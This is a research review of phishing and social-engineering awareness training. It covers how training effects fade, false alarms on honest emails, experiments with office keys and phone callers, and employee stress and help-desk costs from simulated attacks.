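The effect of embedded training is hard to measure because the people who see the lesson are the people who clicked. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 19,341 staff at a large university over 17 campaigns. Employees who had clicked on one simulated attack clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Some people click more often than others, both before and after any lesson, so this difference does not show that the lesson made anyone more likely to click.

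The researchers dealt with this in two ways. First, they estimated how likely each employee was to click, given their earlier clicks and reports, and gave more weight to people who did something unexpected, such as a frequent clicker who did not click. After this weighting, the clickers and non-clickers had similar histories, so their histories were less likely to explain what they did next. Second, the researchers allowed for lasting differences between people, such as having a job that involves opening many links. Their model estimated these differences partly from whether a person had clicked on the first email, and from their department and type of job.

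With neither adjustment, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage points. Weighting alone reduced this to about 9.8 points, allowing for lasting differences alone reduced it to 1.4, and doing both reduced it to 7.1. The combined figure is higher than 1.4 because the standard method of allowing for lasting differences does not work with the weights, so the researchers had to use a simpler version that may leave some of those differences in the estimate. They therefore think the true effect probably lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points.

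The estimate combines the effect of clicking with the effect of the lesson, because everyone who clicked also saw a lesson. So although even its lower limit is above zero, it doesn't show that the lessons backfired. The trial at UC San Diego Health compared people who saw a lesson after clicking with people who saw an error page, and found a small benefit from the lessons.

The content of the page may matter, however. When the page had none of the features that the researchers looked for, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points. When the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and also encouraged reporting, the increase was close to zero. Each page was paired with only one email, so the emails may explain some of this difference. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on a page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within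 ten. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty makes clicking seem safe, much as Lain and colleagues suspected.

### How fast the gains fade

Most evidence on how long people remember their training comes from quizzes. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, gave students an online course that took nearly two hours and included exercises they had to pass. Their average ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails (d′) rose from 1.28 before the course to 2.66 just after it, and was still 2.47 five months later. These results cover only 16 of the 46 people who started the study. Those 16 judged the same emails each time, so practice may have raised their later scores.

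The students lost some skills much faster than others. Some phishing emails relied on a small change to a web address, such as "vodafon.de" for "vodafone.de". The students caught 46% of these before the course, 71% just after it, but only 42% five months later. They remembered almost perfectly how to spot easier tricks, including addresses that had nothing to do with the supposed sender.

Berens and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Reinheimer and colleagues, in which employees in German public administration detected 62% of phishing emails before a tutorial, 80% just after it and 71% four months later. After six months, they were no longer significantly better than before the tutorial. Ho and colleagues cite another study in which the improvement from a single session had disappeared after one month.

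Decay is harder to measure at work, where training produces smaller gains. Caputo and colleagues left about three months between their emails and thought the benefit might have disappeared by then, since Kumaraguru's earlier tests of the PhishGuru lessons had found effects after 28 days. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* used gaps of at least two weeks, partly because earlier research suggested that an exercise's effect lasts 10 to 30 days. That timing may partly explain its more favourable result. If the benefit is mostly a reminder, any extra caution towards legitimate email should fade just as quickly, unless the organisation renews it with monthly tests.

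### Why laboratory results look better

Students in the study by Berens and colleagues missed 37% of phishing emails before their course and 10% just after. No randomised field trial found anything close to that improvement. One reason is that volunteers study the material. Participants in a test of the game Anti-Phishing Phil spent 15 minutes on training, while the typical employee at UC San Diego Health left the lesson within ten seconds. This cannot be the whole explanation, because employees in the trial by Rozema and Davis had to complete their course and still clicked about as often as untrained colleagues.

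The tests also differ in how much attention people can give them. Someone taking a quiz has nothing else to do, while people at work are trying to get through their mail. Berens and colleagues also displayed the address behind each link in their quiz, which an employee normally has to hover over the link to see. The employees whom Caputo and colleagues interviewed already knew standard checks, such as confirming who the sender was. Those who had clicked mostly said that the subject interested them or that they had not been paying careful attention, often because they were working quickly or doing something else.

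This also affects honest mail. A student taking a quiz has time to look twice at an honest email before deciding, and nobody is waiting for a reply. An employee with a full inbox may leave the same email unanswered without judging whether it is honest.

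## How trained people treat honest messages

In several experiments, researchers gave trained people both honest messages and attacks and counted their mistakes on each. Some training made people more suspicious of everything, while other training helped them catch more attacks with no measurable increase in false alarms. But most of these experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest increase.

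### Reading about phishing

In phishing IQ tests, people judge whether a web page or an email is phishing. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people questions from these tests and varied the share of phishing pages from 25% to 100%. The number of pages that participants flagged was unrelated to the number that were phishing. People who can tell phishing pages from honest ones should flag more pages when more of them are phishing.

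Everyone then went through existing educational material and took a second test with different questions. They flagged a much larger share of the pages, but the number they flagged was still unrelated to how many were phishing. Anandpara and colleagues concluded that the education had made people more worried but no better at identifying phishing.

This is good evidence that the participants became more cautious, but weaker evidence that they couldn't tell phishing from honest emails to begin with. The undergraduates in Arizona, for example, rejected phishing emails about 24 percentage points more often than honest ones. People who could tell them apart that well would flag only about 18 percentage points more of the emails in a test that was all phishing than in one that was a quarter phishing. If they differed widely in how readily they flagged any email, a study of 40 people could miss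 that difference. Everyone received the education, so some of the extra caution may have come from having just taken a phishing test.

*Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) summarises a laboratory experiment from *Teaching Johnny Not to Fall for Phish*. Twenty-eight people without technical expertise judged ten websites, then ten more after a fifteen-minute gap. Half spent the gap reading training material from the web, while the other half, the comparison group, read their email or played solitaire. The trained group became significantly better at identifying phishing sites but also raised more false alarms.

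Their average discrimination (d′) rose from 0.81 to 1.43, and their average criterion (c) fell from 0.03 to −0.51, so they became more cautious. The table shows the rates these averages imply. Its last two rows show what the rates would have been if only d′ or only c had changed.

| | Phishing sites rejected | Honest sites rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 65% | 33% |
| After reading | 89% | 42% |
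| If only caution had changed | 82% | 54% |
| If only discrimination had changed | 75% | 23% |

On these figures, the readers learned something, and this prevented some of the false alarms that their extra caution would otherwise have caused. The rise in d′ was not statistically significant, but with only 14 readers, that does not show that they learned nothing. The rise was about as large as the one from the recognition course in the invented example.

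A much larger study also found a downside to training. In *Who falls for phish?*, Sheng, Holbrook and Kumaraguru (2010) gave 1,001 people an online role-playing survey. Educational materials reduced participants' tendency to enter information into phishing pages by 40%, but some of the materials also made people slightly less likely to click on honest links. A sample this large can reveal changes too small to detect among 28 people. Only some of the materials reduced clicks on honest links, so choosing the right ones may avoid the problem.

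### Learning from a game or from a mistake

In the game Anti-Phishing Phil, the player is a young fish who has to eat worms carrying legitimate web addresses and reject worms carrying fake ones. The player loses a life for eating a worm with a fake address and loses time for rejecting one with a legitimate address. Players therefore practise on both kinds of address and find out when they make either kind of mistake.

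*PhishGuru* (Kumaraguru, 2009) describes a field study of the game in which players' average d′ rose from 1.49 to 2.46 and they became less cautious. For someone with no bias toward either answer, that gain in discrimination alone would raise the share of phishing sites rejected from 77% to 89% and cut the share of honest sites rejected from 23% to 11%. Becoming less cautious would mean rejecting even fewer honest sites but accepting a few more phishing sites.

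The game trains people to recognise suspicious web addresses, which is almost exactly the skill the test measures. This skill is less useful for judging an invoice or an email that asks for a reply.

Another game, PHREE, had a similar but less favourable result. *PHREE of Phish*, Pars's master's thesis at the University of Twente, reports a pilot test in which players became much better at identifying phishing emails and kept the improvement for at least a week. Their ability to identify honest emails did not change.

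PhishGuru, the embedded training system that Kumaraguru developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives people no practice with honest messages. People who click a link in a simulated attack see a short comic strip about how the trick works and how to avoid it. In a laboratory test, Kumaraguru asked participants to play an employee called Bobby Smith and deal with his email. They handled 16 emails before the lesson, 16 straight after it and 16 about a week later. Each set included three honest emails with links and two phishing emails that appeared to come from companies where Bobby had an account.

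The 14 people who saw the comic strip after clicking avoided 18% of the phishing emails before the lesson, 68% straight after it and 64% a week later. They kept clicking honest links. Across all groups and stages, participants correctly handled between 86% and 100% of the honest emails with links, which meant clicking the link and doing what the email asked.

This is fairly strong evidence that the lesson did more than add caution. If caution alone had raised the share of phishing emails people avoided from 18% to 68%, correct responses to honest emails would have fallen from about 90% to roughly half. But a small drop could have gone unnoticed, because each group made only 42 decisions about honest links at each stage. The honest emails also came from people and organisations that Bobby dealt with, so they were probably easier to trust than a message from a new customer.

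The experiment had three other groups of the same size. One received the comic strip in an ordinary email, one received an email from a friend that mentioned phishing but taught nothing about it, and one received neither. None of these groups became significantly better at avoiding attacks, and none became less willing to click on honest links. Merely hearing that phishing exists therefore seems to have had no effect on either behavior.

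Anandpara and colleagues, by contrast, found a rise in suspicion, perhaps because their participants knew they were looking for phishing pages. The participants handling Bobby's emails weren't told to look for phishing and had other work to do. Those who received the comic strip by email also spent an average of only 37 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who saw it after clicking. People who barely notice a warning are unlikely to become either safer or less helpful because of it.

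### Honest emails in a field experiment

Role players have nothing to lose by clicking, so their willingness to use honest links may not carry over to real inboxes. Kumaraguru's first field trial, at a Portuguese company, produced too little data on honest email to settle this. The second, School of Phish, took place at Carnegie Mellon in late 2008. The researchers randomly assigned 515 students and staff to three nearly equal groups and sent each person seven simulated attacks and three honest emails over 28 days.

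One group saw a comic-strip lesson if they clicked on the first simulated attack. Another group saw one if they clicked on that attack and a second if they clicked on the attack sent two weeks later. The control group saw no lessons. The table covers only people who clicked on the first attack, because the others received no lesson that day.

| Group | People | Clicked on phishing, day 28 | Clicked on honest email, day 0 | Day 7 | Day 28 |
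|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 90 | 54.4% | 50.0% | 41.1% | 38.9% |
| One lesson | 89 | 27.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| Up to two lessons | 77 | 32.5% | 48.1% | 44.2% | 35.1% |

The lessons reduced clicks on phishing much more than training did in most of the later trials, possibly because all the participants had volunteered. The differences in clicks on honest email were not statistically significant on any of the three days. Kumaraguru took this to confirm that training does not make people less willing to click on honest links.

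The honest emails were a demanding test in one respect, because they looked a lot like phishing. They invited people to earn points in a scavenger hunt about computer security, offered prizes such as a games console and a $250 gift card, and asked recipients to log in with their university password. Someone who had just learned to distrust prizes and requests for passwords had good reason to hesitate. But the university's information security office had sent the emails, and the link led to the university's real login page.

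But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop. On day 28, about 34% of all trained people in the table clicked on the honest email, compared with 39% of the control group. Given the sample size, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 18 percentage points to a rise of 7. If training had caused a drop of ten points, an experiment of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

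The day 0 results show how much chance affected these figures. The researchers sent the honest email after the simulated attack that day, so people in both training groups had seen exactly one lesson. Yet 39% of one group and 48% of the other clicked on the honest email.

The data still provide a test of the narrower claim that the lessons worked only by making people more cautious. By day 28, about 70% of trained people did not click on the phishing email, compared with 46% of the control group. If caution alone had caused that difference, and if not clicking means rejecting an email, clicks on the honest email should have fallen from 39% to about 18%, a slightly larger drop than is consistent with the data. But the data are consistent with caution causing half of the improvement, because clicks on the honest email would then have fallen only to about 27%.

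The calculation also depends on why people did not click. More than half the control group ignored the honest email, and many of them may have had no interest in a scavenger hunt. Extra caution could not reduce clicks among people who would have ignored the email anyway, so any drop in clicks it caused would have been smaller and harder to detect. A better test would use honest emails that almost everyone answers when they trust them, such as a manager's request to confirm a meeting.

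The participants may also have been more willing than most people to answer the university office's emails, since they had already accepted an unexpected invitation from it. The researchers emailed that invitation to 21,351 people, and about 2% joined. All three honest emails came from the same sender, so the study did not test how trained people treat honest emails from colleagues or strangers.

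The study created extra work for the security office and help desks. Blair and colleagues counted 263 inquiries, mostly from people who had recognised a phishing email and were reporting it. One participant complained of having to phone for reassurance that there was no need to change a password. These inquiries resulted from sending fake attacks, and they do not show that anyone had become suspicious of honest mail.

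### What keeps caution in check

Reading about phishing and playing Anti-Phishing Phil had opposite effects on caution. A plausible explanation is that articles about phishing mostly describe attacks, so readers learn many reasons to distrust a message and few to trust one. Players also learn what honest addresses look like, and they lose time when they reject one. Someone who has only read about phishing may never notice that they have started rejecting honest messages.

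Practice on honest items cannot be the whole explanation, because PhishGuru provides none and the laboratory test found no increase in false alarms. The test task may also matter. The readers had to say whether websites were phishing, which invites suspicion, whereas PhishGuru's participants had to work through an inbox. The game also differs from reading in several ways, including practice, feedback, penalties and probably enjoyment, so its results cannot show which matters.

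Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024), in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, varied two of these features separately. They ran two experiments in which people recruited online classified emails before, during and after training. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the 40 training emails were phishing. Everyone earned a point for each correct answer. The 297 people in one experiment also lost a point for each wrong answer, while the 296 in the other did not.

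The share of phishing emails in training had a large effect on how cautious people became. Those who trained on 25% phishing became slightly less cautious, while those who trained on 50% or 75% became more cautious, with the largest change at 75%. The groups that saw more phishing also became more confident in their answers, but not significantly better than the others at telling phishing from honest emails.

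The participants responded sensibly to what they saw, since people need less evidence to reject an email when attacks are common. The habit becomes a problem when people return to an inbox where attacks are rare. Even the 25% group practised on far more phishing than an ordinary employee receives.

A course could therefore reduce false alarms by including many more honest examples, without teaching anything new about attacks. But people would then also miss more attacks, unless the course made them better at telling attacks from honest messages. Practice alone may not do that. In the experiment with penalties, people who trained on equal numbers of phishing and honest emails showed almost no change in d′.

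The penalties made no significant difference to either discrimination or caution. This makes sense because people lost one point for either mistake, a miss or a false alarm, so the best criterion for calling an email an attack stayed the same. The result shows that higher stakes did not help people learn, but not what would happen if rejecting an honest email were penalized more heavily than accepting an attack, or the reverse.

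The penalties in Anti-Phishing Phil favour caution, since losing a life is worse than losing a few seconds. Its players became less cautious anyway, so the penalties are unlikely to be the reason. Singh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which punishing mistakes lowered people's motivation and the number of attacks they caught, even when the researchers combined punishment with rewards. An employer who wants fewer false alarms would probably do better to tell people when they have rejected an honest message than to punish them for it.

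In *Effectiveness of and user preferences for security awareness training methodologies*, Tschakert and Ngamsuriyaroj (2019) would not count training as successful if people missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. They gave 33 computer science students in Thailand videos, a text and two games, including Anti-Phishing Phil, and 16 of the students also attended a class. The training as a whole significantly reduced susceptibility, but the class made no significant difference.

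The students judged 20 screenshots, half of them honest, before and after training. Tschakert and Ngamsuriyaroj also sent eight simulated emails to the students' own inboxes, but all eight were attacks. So even in a study designed with false alarms in mind, the researchers could count them only in the screenshot quiz, where the students knew that some items were fake.

### Honest emails that employees report

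Staff report suspicious emails during ordinary work, so records of these reports avoid the artificial conditions of a quiz. *An Analysis of Phishing Reporting Activity in a Bank* (Doing, Barbaro and colleagues, 2024) covers 50,000 such reports from January 2022 to the start of April 2023, at a bank with about 60,000 employees. An outside company examined each reported email and told the employee what it had found.

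| What the reported email was | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Honest, with no threat | 34.8% |
| Malicious | 26.1% |
| Simulated attack from the bank | 23.4% |
| No direct threat, but dubious motives | 13.3% |
| Not enough information to tell | 2.5% |

Employees reported more honest emails than malicious ones. Excluding simulated attacks, about 45% of reports concerned honest emails. The false alarm rate is instead the share of honest emails that were reported. The bank's employees made about 17,400 reports of honest emails in 15 months, or roughly three for every ten people. If each employee received sixty honest emails a working day, the false alarm rate was about one in 60,000.

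Honest emails make up a large share of the reports because they make up nearly all of the mail, so even very accurate employees would report many of them. But the reports leave out honest emails that people deleted or ignored, so the true number of false alarms could be far higher.

The honest emails that employees reported also had many of the features that employees are trained to watch for. About 80% of them used time pressure, compared with 72% of the reported malicious emails. One peak in reports in December 2022 came from a single honest email that gave employees 60 minutes to change their expired passwords. Employees who reported it were following their training, and the bank could have prevented those false alarms by writing a better email.

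An employee who reports an email may not be refusing the request. If the answer comes back quickly, the employee can check first and help afterwards. At this bank, though, clicking the report button moved the email to the deleted folder, so an employee who learned that it was honest had to retrieve it. Doing and colleagues therefore recommend fast replies. They also suggest telling staff that reporting an honest email that looked suspicious was reasonable, since people who feel they have made a mistake may stop reporting.

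Staff at the bank seemed to report more honest emails around the time of their training. The number of different honest emails reported peaked in February 2022, while most employees were taking a compulsory online course. Reports of honest emails also seemed to increase during and after a wave of simulated attacks that November, while reports of malicious emails did not. Training that made people more suspicious might produce this pattern, but Doing and colleagues call the evidence limited, and elsewhere they find no change they can attribute to the simulated attacks.

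Other explanations are at least as plausible. The records begin only about a month before the course, so there is little earlier data to compare with the February peak. The bank also sent newsletters about phishing during the year, and the number of odd-looking honest emails varies from week to week, as the password email shows. The course taught people to report suspicious messages, so some employees may have begun reporting emails they would previously have deleted. That would raise the count of false alarms even if people were no more suspicious than before.

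The bank had chosen about half its employees at random to receive the simulated attacks, so a difference between the two halves in how often they reported honest emails would have been good evidence that the attacks were the cause. Doing and colleagues combined everyone's reports to protect employees' privacy and did not compare the two halves.

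## Willingness to help strangers and trust at work

An employee can leave a doubtful email for an hour, but a visitor at the door or a caller on the phone expects an immediate answer. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *'Vishing' Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that phone calls (voice phishing, or "vishing") overtook phishing emails in 2025 as a way for attackers to get into organisations. The trials of training against in-person and phone requests are much smaller than the phishing trials, and their main results concern impostors.

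### Handing over keys and installing software

Bullée and his colleagues published the experiment with office keys in 2015 as *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*. Following a script, thirty-one people asked 118 university employees in their offices for their keys. About half of the employees, chosen at random, had received a briefing on the dangers of such requests, how to recognise them and how to respond. Of the employees who had not received the briefing, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had. Given the size of the groups, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 8 to 43 percentage points.

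Half of the visitors also claimed authority, which made no significant difference. An effect of ten or fifteen points could easily have gone undetected in this sample, but many employees apparently help because someone asks, whatever that person's rank.

People underestimate how readily they help strangers. In a survey described in Bullée's article for CREST, only 3% of academic researchers in the Netherlands said they would give their office key to a stranger, and none said they would install software for an unknown caller. Employees who misjudge how readily they help would probably also misjudge whether training had made them less helpful, so researchers need to observe what people do.

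Bullée and colleagues tested a similar briefing against phone callers who offer to stop an employee's computer from sending spam. On one Monday, four students phoned 48 researchers in one university building. Some research groups had received the leaflet and card holder a week earlier, some two weeks earlier and some not at all.

| Group | People | Ran the caller's program |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet, or none they remembered | 26 | 12 (46.2%) |
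| Leaflet one week earlier | 11 | 1 (9.1%) |
| Leaflet two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (54.5%) |

Only one of the eleven people tested after one week ran the program, and one more would have doubled the rate to 18%. The researchers reported a significant difference from the untrained group, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference between one week and two weeks is about as uncertain.

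The groups also differ from the ones originally assigned, because the researchers asked employees after each call whether they remembered the leaflet and counted anyone who did not as untrained. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful anyway, which would exaggerate its benefit. That would not explain the result after two weeks, though, because those eleven people also remembered the leaflet and more than half of them ran the program. They may have known the advice but not thought of it when a friendly caller offered to help.

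Two analyses measure how much training reduces people's vulnerability to social engineering attacks. Bullée and Junger (2020), in *How effective are social engineering interventions?*, combined 37 results from 19 experiments with 23,146 participants. Some of the training was highly effective and some had no effect. Intensive training worked better than light training, and narrowly focused training worked better than broad training. *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, a student thesis from the University of Twente, covers studies from 2015 to 2021 and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call medium.

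Narrow training may be better for honest strangers than broad training, because it should affect fewer of their requests. If it also protects better, an employer deciding between the two would not have to choose between security and helpfulness. This is a prediction, since these analyses did not compare how narrow and broad training affect honest requests.

Games that cover social engineering more broadly have had disappointing results. Muhly (2023), in *SERIOUS GAMING AS CRIME PREVENTION?*, tested one with 180 Swiss reserve soldiers, only some of whom played it. The share who clicked on a phishing email fell from 57.2% before the game to 16.7% and 25.6% in two later tests, but the players did not improve substantially more than the others. Muhly calculated that the study would have needed two or three times as many participants to detect an effect. Kok (2021), in *Weaponize personnel against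 social engineering attacks via gamified active inoculation*, tested a game in the Dutch armed forces that puts players in the attacker's place. Data from the game looked promising, but the experiment found no evidence that the game made people more resistant.

### Phone calls to a fictional secretary

A newer experiment shows both how often people turn a caller down and how they do it. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to play a company secretary and answer three phone calls. The participants did not know that the callers were voice bots. One of the three callers tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. The researchers gave four groups of 60 increasingly strong warnings, and this table shows how each group responded to the attack.

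| Instructions to the secretary | Gave the information | Put the caller off | Refused | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 23 | 11 | 25 | 1 |
| Be careful, because the company has suffered phone attacks | 20 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

("Other" covers false answers and technical faults.) The share who gave away the information fell from 77% to 33%. The mildest warning barely changed the number of refusals, but more people put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Refusals rose only when the researchers listed what counted as sensitive. The difference matters to honest callers, who may still get help if they are asked to send an email but may not if they are refused outright.

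The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the four groups one after another, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the warnings. The participants risked nothing of their own, because the company and its secrets were fictional. Refusing was sometimes right whoever was calling, since even a real IT department should not need an employee's password.

Each participant also took two honest calls, one from a courier who needed public details to deliver a parcel and one from a company interested in a partnership. Comparing these calls across the four groups would show whether a warning about secrets makes people less willing to share harmless facts, but the figures above come only from the attack calls. Even the full comparison would leave out honest callers who need something sensitive, and a careful secretary is most likely to turn those callers away.

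Another way to protect people is to warn them during the call. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) made recorded scam calls to 72 people, half of them legally blind. Some heard no warning, some a short one and some a longer one that described the scam. Only two people followed the scam's instruction to press a key, and both had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Since nobody in the group without a warning pressed the key, the experiment could not show that warnings made anyone safer.

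The study did identify a problem for honest callers. Phone networks sometimes mislabel their calls "Scam Likely", and screen readers may then fail to read out the number, so a blind person can't recognise a call from a doctor or colleague and answer it.

### The missing honest visitor

Neither of Bullée's experiments included an honest requester, so they cannot show whether training made employees less helpful to honest people in general. Employees can respond only to what they see and hear, so an honest technician with the same story as the impostors and no better proof of identity would presumably also have got the key from 62.5% of untrained employees and 37.0% of trained ones. But real technicians often have a badge, an appointment or a manager who can vouch for them, and nobody knows how the briefing affects the way employees treat them.

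The briefing raised the share of employees who refused an impostor from 37.5% to 63.0%. Under signal detection theory, the effect on honest visitors depends on why refusals rose. If greater caution explains the whole increase, employees' criterion for refusing shifted by about 0.65 standard deviations. The same shift would raise refusals of well-prepared honest visitors from, say, 10% to about 26%. If the briefing instead taught employees to notice what impostors lack, refusals of honest visitors might stay at 10% or even fall.

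To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to send both honest visitors and impostors, assigned at random to trained and untrained employees. The honest visitors would open with the same words as the impostors but could prove who they were. Whoever recorded the results should not know which employees had been trained. Detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 26% would require honest visits to about 90 trained and 90 untrained employees, which a university could easily arrange. Detecting a rise of five points would require nearly 700 in each group.

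The experiment should also include favours the training does not cover, such as looking after a parcel or explaining where an office is. If trained employees refused more of these too, the briefing would have made them less willing to help strangers in general. Repeating the visits after a week, two weeks and several months would show whether any loss of helpfulness lasts as long as the protection.

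### What people learn from refusing

Psychologists who study trust disagree on that last question. One reason to expect a lasting loss is that people who refuse a request seldom find out whether they were right. A new receptionist who believes callers never lie will help everybody, and may eventually learn from a dishonest caller that this belief is wrong. Another who believes half of callers lie will turn away those who seem suspicious, and never discover that nearly all of them were honest.

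Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested this idea in *Why So Cynical?* Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each of them with money in a game. They greatly underestimated how many of them were trustworthy, even when paid for accuracy. Some participants then learned what every stranger had done, some learned only about the strangers they had trusted, and others learned nothing. Those who learned about everyone became less cynical than the other two groups. The experiment shows that full feedback can correct needless distrust, but not that one-sided feedback creates it, because the participants were too cynical from the start.

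This suggests that training could make people too cautious and that ordinary experience would then fail to correct them. Simulated phishing gives the same lopsided feedback. An employee who clicks on a fake attack hears about it within seconds, while one who deletes a customer's question usually hears nothing. Checking before deciding avoids the problem, because an employee who phones the IT department to check on a visitor also finds out when the visitor was honest. The problem is also smaller with colleagues, since a colleague who does not get a file will usually ask again. The lasting harm should therefore fall mostly on strangers, who tend to give up.

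Distrust could also make people worse at judging others. *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) used questionnaires to measure how much people trusted others in general, and found that trusting people were not more gullible. Trusting people paid more attention than distrustful people did to signs that someone might be untrustworthy, and they were better at predicting other people's choices in a game that offered a chance to exploit a partner. Yamagishi's explanation is that distrustful people avoid dealing with strangers and so get less practice at judging them.

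If he is right, a course that teaches general suspicion could gradually lower discrimination as well as raise false alarms. A course that lets people practise on both honest and dishonest callers should do the opposite. But the link between trust and skill is a correlation, and skill may lead to trust instead, because trusting others is less risky for people who judge them well. In that case, making someone more suspicious would change their criterion but not their skill.

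Timothy Levine's *Truth-Default Theory* (2014) gives more reason to expect caution to fade. Levine argues that people ordinarily assume others are honest, often without considering that they might not be. The habit serves them well because most of what people tell one another is true. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else.

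A security briefing is a warning of this kind. It should make people suspicious while they have it in mind, and their usual trust should return when they stop thinking about it. That fits the telephone experiment, where employees who still remembered the leaflet after two weeks complied about as often as untrained ones. It may also explain why so few people in the survey expected to give up their keys, since a question about handing a key to a stranger makes people think of deception in a way that a polite visitor does not.

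Levine's theory implies that any loss of helpfulness should disappear along with the protection, unless the employer keeps repeating the warning. The one-sided feedback account implies that some of the loss could remain. The telephone experiment favours Levine's theory, but only weakly, because just eleven people were tested after two weeks and none of them received an honest call. Both accounts could be partly right. Most employees rarely meet a stranger who wants a key, so they may forget a briefing long before they have refused enough people to become cynical. Receptionists who deal with strangers all day would be better people to study, because they have more chances to refuse them.

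### Stress and confidence after simulated attacks

Inside an organisation, the person deceiving an employee may be a colleague from the security department. Volkamer and colleagues warned in 2020 that such deception could damage trust, confidence and working relationships, and some later studies have measured some of these possible effects.

In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed employees of a manufacturing company that had sent a simulated phishing attack to more than 16,000 people. About 27% clicked the link and 18% used the button for reporting phishing. An invitation to a questionnaire appeared immediately afterwards, and 408 people completed it.

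| Average answer | Clicked (309 people) | Reported (99 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now, from 1 to 10 | 5.40 | 3.39 |
| Stress on an average working day, from 1 to 10 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| Confidence in dealing with phishing, from 1 to 5 | 3.56 | 4.10 |

The people who clicked were clearly more stressed than those who reported the email. But their stress was about the same as on their own average working day, while the people who reported the email were well below theirs, so much of the gap may come from the relief or satisfaction of having caught the attack. When asked how they felt compared with just before they clicked or reported, those who had clicked felt slightly more stressed on average and those who had reported felt slightly less, so clicking probably did cause some stress. The study did not follow people long enough to show whether the stress lasted.

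The difference in confidence is harder to interpret because the researchers did not measure confidence before the attack. Failing the test may have lowered people's confidence, or less confident people may have been more likely to fail. There is some direct evidence that failing lowered confidence, since 18 of the 196 people who had clicked and then answered the open questions described a loss. One wrote that they had been sure they could recognise phishing until they clicked. But of the 21 employees the researchers interviewed, eight thought the campaign had increased their confidence and only four reported a loss.

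Most of these employees liked being tested. Of the 268 people who gave usable answers to the open questions, 84% considered the campaign effective, including 82% of those who had clicked. All 21 interviewees saw it as positive, and more than half wanted fake attacks more often. They mentioned protecting the company, practising safely and enjoying the challenge. Only two people who answered the open questions said the campaign was ineffective because it created mistrust.

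This counts against the idea that simulations generally make staff resentful. It is weaker evidence about the whole company, because only about 5% of those who clicked or reported completed the questionnaire. Employees who felt tricked may have closed the page or suspected that the questionnaire was part of the trick. A few answers were also very negative, including one from an employee who now felt "worthless within the company". Approval is also no evidence that the simulated attacks teach people anything, since training made little difference in the larger field trials.

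The interviews also suggest that campaigns may make colleagues less helpful to each other. Eight of the 21 interviewees believed that staff should not talk about a campaign while it was running, because a warning would spoil the test. Schöps and colleagues note that employees who mistake a real attack for a simulation might then fail to warn anyone, though they did not observe this. If it did happen, the training would weaken one of a company's easiest defences, which is employees warning each other.

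How an organisation responds to a mistake also matters. A CREST project surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that more than 90% of organisations used sanctions in their campaigns. It then compared three responses to mistakes in an experiment, and all three reduced susceptibility.

| Response to a mistake | Work on the main task | Anxiety and mental workload | Perceived fairness |
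|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory training course | Worse | Higher | Lower |
| Loss of a performance payment | No harm reported | Higher | Lower |
| Brief training message | No harm reported | No harm reported | No harm reported |

This is the clearest measured evidence that resisting phishing can reduce how much other work people get done, and that this loss is avoidable. It also complicates the case for making people finish a lesson before they return to work. The companies that Tóth and colleagues followed required this, and attacks on them succeeded less often, but the success rate of attacks does not measure how much other work the lessons displaced.

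### Costs and trust

The extra work begins before an organisation sends its first fake attack. Brunken and colleagues calculated that the company with more than 30,000 employees spent 1,794.5 hours choosing a supplier, worth about €54,000 in wages, not counting the price of the product. The project team spent 87% of those hours. The cost is small for a company of that size, at less than €2 per employee, and it is weak evidence of how helpful the rest of the staff were.

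The reports from staff are more revealing. A manager recalled that the company's earlier trial, on about 500 people, had produced about 500 false-positive tickets a month, or one per person, which staff had to process by hand. At the bank that Doing and colleagues studied, employees reported about one honest email a month for every 50 people. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the company's figure is a recollection and the manager did not say how many of the tickets concerned honest emails, but the difference is large. Volkamer and colleagues report having seen several organisations stop or shrink their campaigns because the extra work overwhelmed their help desks.

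Some of Volkamer and colleagues' other warnings are still predictions. They argue that employees who fail a test may conclude that they cannot recognise phishing at all, and then report every message they are not completely sure of. Some employees told Schöps and colleagues that they had lost confidence, which would be the first step, but Schöps and colleagues did not check whether these employees went on to report more legitimate emails. Volkamer and colleagues also expect that a sender who has to confirm messages several times an hour will lose patience. They say distrust between colleagues could grow until, in the worst case, a mediator has to step in.

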